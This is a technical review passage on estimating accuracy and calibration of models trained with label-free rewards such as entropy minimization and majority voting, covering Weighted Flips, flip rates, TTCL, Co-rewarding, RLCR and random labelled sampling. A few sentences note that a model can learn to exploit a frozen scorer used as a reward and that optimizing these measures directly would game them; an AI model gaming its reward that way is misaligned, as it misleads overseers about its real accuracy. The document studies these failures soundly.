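The result is evidence that a signal can still rank answers by likely correctness after a model is trained to maximize it. It doesn't show whether the level of confidence matches accuracy, because self-certainty is not a probability. Zhao and colleagues also trained a third model with majority-vote rewards, and it scored 63.6% on MATH-500, the same as the model trained with correctness rewards. Sampling repeated answers from these two models would show how their agreement differs at equal accuracy, but the published test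 covers only self-certainty in the first two models.

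## Signals read from how a model changes during training

A trained model's confidence and agreement describe only its final state. The model can end up equally certain of its answers to two questions even if it was sure of one answer from the start and changed the other halfway through training. Records of the training show this difference, and several groups have used them to estimate accuracy or find likely errors.

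### The two phases of entropy minimization

Press and colleagues studied why entropy minimization first helps a classifier and later harms it. A classifier converts each image into a vector of internal features, called an embedding, and its last layer assigns a class to that vector. They adapted a ResNet-50 to corrupted ImageNet images with Tent for 50,000 steps and tracked two quantities:

- **Silhouette score:** how tightly the embeddings form separate clusters.
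- **Shift distance:** how far the centers of these clusters are from the average embeddings of the classes on ordinary images.

Entropy minimization made the clusters of similar images tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. The shift distance hardly changed while accuracy rose but grew while it fell, when larger shifts went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). So entropy minimization first gathers similar images close to the positions the last layer associates with each class, and later the clusters drift away from those positions. Because they stay tight as they drift, low entropy can't be used to tell when the drift begins.

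This account helps explain why Tent's accuracy gain fell only from 12.4 to 10.5 points when Press and colleagues removed every image the model initially classified correctly. These images made up 45% of the data and had the lowest entropy on average. Even with every image removed whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points. Apparently, wrong predictions can still help pull similar images together.

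The shift distance would be a natural warning sign of the second phase, but calculating it requires the original data, which users often lack during adaptation. Press and colleagues therefore used a simpler quantity, the number of predictions that change.

### How Weighted Flips works

Their method, Weighted Flips, has five steps:

1. Classify 1,000 of the new images with the original model, and record each predicted class and its confidence.
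2. Adapt the model to the new data with 1,000 steps of entropy minimization.
3. Classify the same 1,000 images again. An image whose predicted class has changed counts as a flip.
4. Weight each flip by the percentile of its original confidence, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most confident, and add up the weights.
5. Convert the total x into an accuracy in percent with a fitted curve:

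estimated accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

Fitting the curve requires labeled data. Press and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet images and some types of corruption they had set aside. If 100 images flip with an average weight of 0.3, the total is 30 and the estimated accuracy is 66%. If 300 images flip with an average weight of 0.4, the total is 120 and the estimated accuracy is 42%.

The result estimates the accuracy of the original model, not the adapted one. When the original model is accurate on a dataset, its embeddings already form clear clusters, so entropy minimization moves them little. When the embeddings are poorly clustered, entropy minimization has to move many of them to form tight clusters, and the predicted classes of those images change in the process.

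The adapted model's accuracy also depends on whether the flips correct errors or introduce them. Suppose the original model classifies 600 of the 1,000 images correctly and 200 predictions flip. If 150 flips correct an error, 20 introduce one and 30 change one wrong class to another, the adapted model gets 730 images right. If instead 20 flips correct an error and 150 introduce one, it gets 470 right. Weighted Flips would give the same estimate in both cases if the flips had the same total weight.

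The successive-version estimator, which failed in the AETTA experiments, also counted changed predictions, but only across a single update. Weighted Flips allows more time for predictions to change and uses labeled data to fit the conversion from changes to accuracy. Its error depended on that time, averaging 10.1 points on ten datasets when Press and colleagues stopped the adaptation after 50 steps, 3.0 after 500 and 4.1 after 1,000.

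### How accurate the estimates are

Press and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets, including corrupted photographs, drawings and images designed to fool classifiers. They also tested COT, which compares the distributions of the model's outputs on the new and original data. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column, calculated from their results, leaves out one dataset of deliberately obfuscated images.

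| Estimator | All 23 datasets | Without the obfuscated images |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| DoC | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| ATC | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| COT | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Weighted Flips | 5.75 | 5.8 |

On the obfuscated images, average confidence and ATC were both off by 99.9 points, which accounts for a large part of ATC's average error. ATC was more accurate than Weighted Flips on 10 of the other 22 datasets. The main advantage of Weighted Flips is that it avoids very large errors. Its largest error was 21.6 points, whereas ATC was off by 36.3 points on one set of infographics.

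The comparison also favors Weighted Flips somewhat, because its curve was fitted to labeled corrupted images and the other methods used none. A regression fitted to such images also improved DoC in tests by Guillory and colleagues. The table does not show how well confidence estimates accuracy after entropy minimization, because all the methods estimate the accuracy of the unadapted model.

The weights contribute little. Counting all flips equally and fitting a straight line gave an average error of 6.1 points. The curve matters more, because its estimates always fall between about 4.5% and 75.7%, a range that suits the ResNet-50 it was fitted to but not a much more accurate classifier. Refitting the curve for a vision transformer reduced the average error on ten datasets from 6.6 to 4.2 points.

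The method also needs enough predictions to change. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at most five predictions flipped per dataset on average, and the error in estimated accuracy was 16.6 points even with a refitted curve. An inaccurate model can therefore flip few predictions because it barely responds to the training.

### Confidence compared with the original model

Weighted Flips gives one estimate for a whole dataset. To find individual errors, one can compare the confidence in each prediction before and after adaptation. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) applied this comparison to a classifier adapted with Tent, which went through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 50 times without a reset. For each image, the paper measured how much the probability of the original model's predicted class had changed.

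Tent raises the probability of whichever class the model favors, yet for wrong predictions this probability mostly fell. The change in probability separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the adapted model's confidence. Both figures come from the same adapted model, so they are direct evidence that changes during training can retain information that final confidence has lost.

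Lee and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all images share. Two images that the model correctly classifies as cats push the parameters in similar directions, while a dog that it mistakes for a cat pushes them in a different direction. If right predictions dominate, their combined effect can lower the dog's probability of "cat" by more than its own update raises it. This may also explain why entropy fell almost as much for wrong answers as for right ones in prompt tuning, where the model adapts to each image alone, so no other images can counteract the update.

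Part of the high AUROC may simply be due to the measure also detecting flips, where adaptation changes the predicted class. If the original model gives an image 0.70 for "dog" and the adapted model gives it 0.96 for "cat", the final confidence is high, but the probability of "dog" has fallen by at least 0.66. After the 50 rounds, Tent had an error rate of 45.8%, compared with 18.3% for the original model, so many of the flips must have replaced a right prediction with a wrong one. The signal could be weaker after successful adaptation, when more flips correct errors.

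Lee and colleagues also used the signal to choose training images. When Tent updated only on images whose probability had not fallen, its error rate after 50 rounds was 14.1%. The selection needs no labels, but the original model must also classify every image. Comparing raw class scores instead of probabilities raised Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C from 42.3% to 72.1%, because the scores tended to increase for right and wrong predictions alike.

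### How long a language model lasts before it collapses

For language models, He and colleagues predict something other than accuracy from how a model responds to training. Models differ widely in how long they can train on majority-vote rewards before they collapse. The Model Collapse Step measures this as the training step at which reward accuracy (the share of correct rewards) drops below 1%.

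The researchers measured the collapse step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families on the DAPO problems, and separately trained each model with correctness rewards. Models that collapsed later gained more accuracy on AIME 2024 from the correctness rewards. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one.

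A plausible reason is that a model whose confident answers are usually right receives mostly correct rewards, so it can learn from its own votes for longer. Initial entropy was not a good substitute for the collapse step. He and colleagues compared a base model with a further-trained version in two model families, and in both the base model started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner.

The Model Collapse Step predicts how much a model will gain from further training, relative to other models. It does not estimate the model's current accuracy or identify its right answers. Smaller batches or more rollouts make models collapse sooner, so a given step does not correspond to a fixed gain in percentage points. These changes left the order of the models fairly stable, however.

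The sample has only seven models, and in the fastest setting they formed two groups. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. A strong correlation could therefore come mainly from the difference between the groups, even if the measure could not rank the models within each group.

He and colleagues estimate that the seven short runs use 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training with correctness rewards. Reward accuracy is measured against the true answers, although they present the measure as label-free. A user without labels would need another way to detect the collapse, such as the sudden jump in agreement that Shafayat and colleagues observed, and would have to test whether this substitute ranks models in the same order.

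### Flip rates before a question locks in

Lin and colleagues try to detect when majority-vote training is about to lock a model into a wrong answer to a question. They define a question's flip rate as the share of recent votes, five by default, in which the majority answer differed from the previous one. If the majority answers are 15, 12, 15, 12, 12 and 12, the answer changed in three of the last five votes, so the flip rate is 0.6. If 12 also wins the next three votes, the flip rate falls to 0.

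In their runs, flip rates rose while several answers were competing and fell once one answer took over. Accuracy dropped visibly only after that, so a falling flip rate can be an early warning, before the drop shows up in accuracy measurements.

Questions decided by chance in the race described by Hwang and colleagues are more likely to have had a high flip rate earlier in training. So the history of flips may also help identify them, which final agreement cannot do.

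Lin and colleagues use this history in a method called TTRL-Guard. It classes a question as high-risk if its flip rate was ever above 0.3 and its average agreement over the last five votes is above 0.5. Each high-risk question has a 70% chance of being skipped in the update, but the method skips at most a quarter of the questions per step. While the flip rate is still high, the method reduces the majority reward and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, so that they do not disappear too quickly.

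The high-risk label means that a question was contested, not that the winning answer is wrong. In the example, 12 would receive the same label if it were the right answer. A wrong answer that wins every vote from the beginning keeps a flip rate of 0, as does a right answer that always wins. The method slightly reduces the reward for any answer that has led for long without a challenge, whether it is right or wrong.

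Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 29.2% with TTRL-Guard and 24.1% with ordinary TTRL for the Llama model, and 45.5% and 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model got worse on 28.0% of MATH-500 questions with TTRL-Guard, compared with 60.2% with ordinary TTRL, although the counts behind the 60.2% figure are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best for models that initially solve about 30% to 70% of the questions, and warn that settings tuned on one dataset may perform worse on another.

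### When these measures influence the training

Someone who has only the finished model cannot use any of these measures. Weighted Flips and the change in confidence require the original model, and flip rates require a record of the votes during training. Each measure also depends on how the training ran, and can stop indicating accuracy if it is used to guide the training.

Lin and colleagues found that flip rates peaked earlier and lower with TTRL-Guard than in ordinary TTRL. A low flip rate in a TTRL-Guard run may partly reflect the intervention, so a threshold chosen on ordinary runs might not work as well. Lin and colleagues take the timing as causal evidence that controlling flips improves accuracy. But the method changes the rewards, which affect both flips and accuracy, so the timing alone cannot establish this.

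Directly optimizing these measures would probably be worse. A model trained to avoid flips could succeed by not changing at all, and Weighted Flips would then estimate its accuracy at 75.7% on any dataset. Someone could similarly delay the Model Collapse Step by training on only 32 questions, since He and colleagues never saw a collapse with so few, but the delay would not indicate how much the model could gain from correctness rewards.

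The change in confidence would fail in a different way, by tending to rank wrong predictions above right ones. The original model's probabilities are fixed, so maximizing the change is the same as maximizing the probability of the original prediction. If this probability reached 1 on every image, a prediction that started at 0.9 would gain 0.1, and one that started at 0.6 would gain 0.4. Right predictions usually start with higher confidence, so they would tend to gain less.

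## Keeping the measured signal apart from the trained one

Majority-vote training ruins agreement as an accuracy signal because it rewards the same votes used to measure certainty. One possible remedy is to let training raise agreement but estimate accuracy from something else. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most direct attempt, test-time calibration learning. The model states a numerical confidence after each answer. Training still uses majority voting to reward the answers, but it fits the stated confidence to a record of mostly older votes.

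### Two rewards for two parts of a response

For each question, TTCL samples 32 rollouts and compares them with the recorded votes on that question. Each rollout gets two rewards:

- **Correctness reward:** 1 if the answer matches the majority answer in the record, and 0 otherwise. This reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens.
- **Calibration reward:** −(c − s)², where c is the stated confidence and s is the share of recorded votes for the rollout's own answer. This reward updates only the confidence tokens.

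In the earlier question, five of eight votes went to the wrong answer, 12, two went to the right answer, 15, and one went to 9. A rollout that answers 12 gets a correctness reward of 1 and has a target confidence of 0.625. A rollout that answers 15 gets a correctness reward of 0 and has a target of 0.25. If both state a confidence of 0.9, their calibration rewards are −0.08 and −0.42. Training therefore makes 12 more frequent without pushing its stated confidence to 1. But the wrong answer still has a higher target than the right one, because the targets are based only on votes.

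With a single combined reward, a good solution could lose reward because of the confidence number stated at its end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, one from Ma and colleagues, that also apply the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. Both use true labels. The separation is incomplete because one network produces all the tokens, so an update to the reasoning can still change the stated confidence.

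### The feedback loop and the lagged record

If the targets came from the current rollouts, the two rewards would reinforce each other. The correctness reward would raise the majority answer's vote share, and therefore its target confidence. The model could end up giving the same wrong answer every time with a confidence of 1, which would maximize both rewards.

TTCL slows this loop with a target cache, a record that starts with the untrained model's votes. The record stays fixed during each pass over the questions, then becomes 99% of the old record plus 1% of the latest votes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues made 40 passes over the small AMC and AIME benchmarks and 10 over the others, so the untrained model's votes still made up about two-thirds of the final record for AMC and AIME and about nine-tenths for the others.

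Suppose every new vote on the example question goes to the answer 12 from the first pass onward. The target for 12 rises from 0.625 to 0.75 after 40 passes and would reach 0.98 after 300, so the cache only delays the loop. In the published runs, the cache changed so little that a fixed record would have given similar targets.

To show what happens without the cache, Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 with targets from the current rollouts. On four questions, the rollouts increasingly agreed on a wrong answer while mean confidence rose toward 1, which confirms that the loop can occur. But the researchers present these questions as examples of the failure and give no overall accuracy, ECE or AUROC for the run, so it is unclear how much of TTCL's calibration depends on the cache.

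### Results on mathematics and factual questions

Each run trained and tested a model on the same benchmark, without using the answers in training. The table shows five of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 20.4 → 28.3 | 0.739 → 0.065 | 0.652 → 0.856 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 16.3 → 20.4 | 0.807 → 0.261 | 0.692 → 0.878 |
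| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.4 → 89.0 | 0.183 → 0.131 | 0.717 → 0.830 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC | 21.9 → 40.9 | 0.611 → 0.128 | 0.518 → 0.617 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 9.6 → 10.1 | 0.831 → 0.367 | 0.703 → 0.816 |

ECE fell in all 24 combinations, and AUROC rose in all 23 where the model got at least one answer right. Stated confidence therefore moved closer to actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, while the same run trained the answers on majority votes. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's mean confidence fell from 0.951 to 0.325, only about 4 points above its final accuracy. But AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, and the model's right answers come from a small share of them.

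The remaining errors go in both directions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B ended with a mean confidence of 0.769 and an accuracy of 89.0%, so it was underconfident. A record made mostly of old votes would have this effect, because it does not keep up as right answers become more frequent. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's mean confidence was 0.349 although only about 10% of its answers were right. (In another comparison, Zhang, Peng and colleagues give an ECE of 0.244 for the same model and benchmark, so the exact size of this error is uncertain.)

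Majority votes can supply a usable confidence target if the target is the vote share rather than a yes-or-no label. In a variant that used the label, stated confidence had to match whether the answer was the majority answer. This pushes the confidence of every majority answer toward 1, whether it has 30% of the votes or 90%. With this target, Qwen3-4B reached a similar accuracy of 26.7% on AIME 2024, but its ECE was 0.595 and its AUROC 0.574.

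Calibration was much worse with only the correctness reward than with both rewards. With only the calibration reward, ECE was low but accuracy dropped. Neither experiment tests the effect of separating the tokens.

### What the bound of 2ε covers

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on how far TTCL's calibration objective can be from the ideal one. Let p* be the probability that a response is right, s the vote share that serves as its target, and ε the average of |s − p*|. TTCL minimizes the average of (c − s)², whereas the ideal objective is the average of (c − p*)². The difference for one response is

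(c − s)² − (c − p*)² = (p* − s)(2c − s − p*).

The second factor is between −2 and 2, so the two averages differ by at most 2ε, whatever confidence the model states.

The bound guarantees little unless ε is small, and measuring ε requires labels. Suppose 90% of the original votes on a question went to a wrong answer. Then s is 0.9, p* is 0, and the bound on the difference between the objectives is 1.8, which rules out nothing because neither objective can exceed 1. A confidence of 0.9 has no error under TTCL's objective but an error of 0.81 under the ideal one.

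The bound can be uninformative even when vote shares are well calibrated. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer the model has already given is either right or wrong, so p* is 0 or 1. If answers with a vote share of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, ε is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 2ε is 0.96.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* gives a more useful inequality. At any stated confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and the average vote share plus the gap between the average vote share and accuracy. In the example with a vote share of 0.6, the second gap is zero. Unlabeled votes can help shrink the first gap but not the second, which is large when the model is consistently wrong.

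The method in that work learns to predict from one response whether a second will agree with it, so it needs only two responses per question to calibrate confidence to vote shares. It would have to collect these responses before majority-vote training, because afterward nearly all pairs would agree and it would learn to predict a confidence near 1 for everything.

### Rephrased questions and a slower copy of the model

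Other methods separate the source of the pseudo-labels from the answers they reward, mainly to prevent a collapse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, propose three versions:

- **Co-rewarding-I** rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the reverse.
- **Co-rewarding-II** takes the majority answer from a second copy of the model, whose weights follow those of the trained model with a delay.
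- **Co-rewarding-III** combines the two, so the slower copy votes on the other wording of the question.

Rephrasing a question makes it harder to earn the reward with an answer that depends on the exact wording. But a model that answers 7 to everything also answers 7 to the rephrased question, so it still gets the full reward. With the slower copy, a new behavior earns the full reward only after the copy has learned it too.

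Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that Co-rewarding makes training more stable and improves on other methods without labels by an average of 3.31%. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 93.7% of GSM8K problems after training on the MATH dataset with Co-rewarding-I, compared with 89.8% after training with ordinary majority voting. When Wang and colleagues tested training with rephrased questions on small benchmarks, it was less accurate than TTRL in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and more accurate in two. Each method collapsed three times. The advantage of rephrasing may therefore be limited to large training sets, where ordinary majority voting is more likely to collapse.

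The best evidence on accuracy estimation comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues. They tested models that the Co-rewarding group had trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training reward | MATH-500: accuracy (%) | Confidence | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy (%) | Confidence | ECE |
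|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 0.911 | 0.305 | 13.8 | 0.911 | 0.773 |
| Self-certainty | 83.2 | 0.964 | 0.132 | 20.0 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Token entropy | 79.0 | 0.967 | 0.177 | 14.2 | 0.960 | 0.818 |
| Majority vote | 78.2 | 0.962 | 0.180 | 12.1 | 0.943 | 0.822 |
| Co-rewarding | 81.0 | 0.967 | 0.157 | 15.0 | 0.947 | 0.797 |

Confidence rose under every reward, and by about as much with Co-rewarding as with majority voting. On MATH-500, ECE still fell, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. On AIME 2024, ECE rose for the three of the four trained models whose accuracy rose little or fell. Average token probability was already far too high to be a good estimate of accuracy before training, and these rewards raised it somewhat further. The test did not include AUROC.

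Co-rewarding can therefore protect training, at least in its developers' experiments, but it does not keep the level of confidence close to accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a small exception. Its confidence fell slightly on four of five benchmarks after Co-rewarding, but was still 0.81 or higher on all five.

### Stored answers and stored confidences

Wang and colleagues' method caches the rollouts on a question when all of them first give the same answer. If a later majority favors a different answer, the model trains on the cached rollouts instead of the new votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 58.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with this cache and 56.3% without it.

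Caching answers protects training against forgetting but does not improve the accuracy signal. The method saves an answer only once the votes are unanimous, and by then agreement no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the unanimous answer is wrong, the cache helps preserve it.

*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) stores confidences from earlier training steps to improve the vote. When Qwen3-8B was trained on AMC, token-level confidence kept rising until about step 100, so values from different steps were not comparable. The method fits two bell curves to the confidences at each step, one for a high-confidence group and one for a low-confidence group. It then shifts the older values so that the midpoint between their two groups matches the current midpoint. The pooled values help decide which rollouts get a vote.

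The shift corrects for drift in the level of confidence, but only relative to the current model. If that model is overconfident, the corrected values are too. The shift also adds the same constant to all values from one step, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot restore a ranking that training has damaged. The correction therefore helps training by making pseudo-labels more accurate, but it does not turn confidence into an estimate of accuracy.

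Yang and colleagues compared majority-vote labels with true labels when training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote labels, and accuracy leveled off soon after agreement reached its maximum. In response, they give less weight to questions with few different answers, which slows the rise in agreement, but the reward still favors higher agreement.

### Calibration rewards that use true labels

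With labels, a reward can make confidence match correctness itself. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and correctness, to the usual reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a probability of q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is largest at q = p, where it equals p². With q = p, an answer that is right 90% of the time earns 0.81 on average, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

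Not every calibration score has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a calibrated model would earn −0.19 on average for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0 for an answer with no chance of being right. It would therefore earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

On HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for ordinary correctness rewards. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a stated confidence p with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is algebraically the same as RLCR's reward. In that paper's experiment, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

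Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) keeps confidence usable as an estimate of accuracy, and because it uses true labels, it does not reward wrong majority answers. But the calibration may not carry over to other kinds of question. Damani and colleagues still measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on six benchmarks they had not used in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, and its ECE on the factual questions in Natural Questions was 0.730.

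Applying TTCL to the unlabeled factual questions then reduced the ECE to 0.290. On AIME 2024, however, applying TTCL after RLCR lowered AUROC from 0.936 to 0.907. Vote shares are useful where label-based calibration has failed to transfer, but they can slightly weaken a ranking that is already good.

### Estimates from before training

Estimating a trained model's accuracy does not require making its confidence trustworthy. One option is to record the untrained model's votes on the same questions and, after training, look up the share of those votes that went to each of the trained model's answers.

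In the earlier example with three kinds of question, the majority answers began with vote shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only those at 0.5 were wrong. After long training, accuracy is 0.70 and agreement is 1. The shares recorded before training average 0.69 for the final answers, and they are still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Their average is close to the accuracy partly by luck, because the shares are too low for right answers and too high for wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.31.

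The lookup would also reveal a collapse. If the trained model answers 7 to every question, few of the old votes will have gone to 7, so the estimated accuracy will be close to zero. But the lookup would underestimate accuracy if training led the model to a right answer it had never given before, since that answer would have a recorded share of zero.

TTCL tests this idea indirectly by training stated confidence toward a record made up mostly of old votes. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compare TTCL with other ways of obtaining confidence, but not with the recorded vote shares. Looking up the vote share might therefore work as well as the trained confidence on questions with recorded votes.

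### Scoring answers with another model

After a model is trained, a frozen model can score its answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an instruction-tuned model's response to its base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the tokens as the confidence score. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced ECE on TriviaQA's factual questions from 0.173 to 0.031. On SQuAD, which also has short answers, ECE fell from 0.526 to 0.296, so confidence was still much too high.

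The method works less well for long reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found that confidence from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models it tested. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues applied BaseCal to Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks, the average ECE was 0.409 and the average AUROC was 0.652. Averages over a long solution probably depend mostly on easy tokens, which are weak evidence of whether the result is right.

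These tests used models that had not been trained to maximize majority agreement or confidence. For models that have, a frozen scorer has the clear advantage that training cannot change it. But the original model will also give high probability to a wrong answer it already favored, and to padding or repetition. The scores must also stay out of the reward, because a model can learn to exploit a frozen scorer, as Zhao and colleagues found.

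An unrelated model may make different errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the answer once and calculates that model's perplexity on it, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.2. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give a perplexity of 7.1, which indicates disagreement. Converting perplexity into an accuracy percentage requires labeled data, and the signal misses errors that both models make. There seems to be no test of this signal on models trained to maximize their own confidence or agreement.

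### Checking a random sample

The most dependable option is to label a small random sample of the questions and count how many the trained model gets right. If the true accuracy is p and the sample has n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With an accuracy of 70% and 200 labels, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points. In 95% of such samples, the estimate would be within about 6.4 points of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error would take 800 labels.

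This calculation works for both collapsed and improved models because it does not depend on how training has changed the model's confidence or agreement. Every accuracy figure for a trained model in the experiments above comes from checking answers this way. By contrast, agreement probably overestimated single-answer accuracy by nearly 60 points after majority-vote training on AIME 2024.

The 200 labels should cover 200 different questions. If a model gives the same answer each time, checking eight answers to each of 25 questions provides only 25 independent observations, and the standard error is 9.2 points. The sample must also be random, because labeling only the answers with high agreement would miss the errors on other questions. If someone uses the same sample to choose the best of many checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on that sample will tend to be too high.

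The labels can also show whether any signal still helps find errors. With 140 right and 60 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, small enough to distinguish it from 0.5. If the signal ranks answers well, the same labels can be used to fit a new threshold or a new conversion from confidence to accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on many labeled answers from a model trained with correctness rewards. On HotpotQA, the classifier had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, far better than the trained model's own stated confidence.
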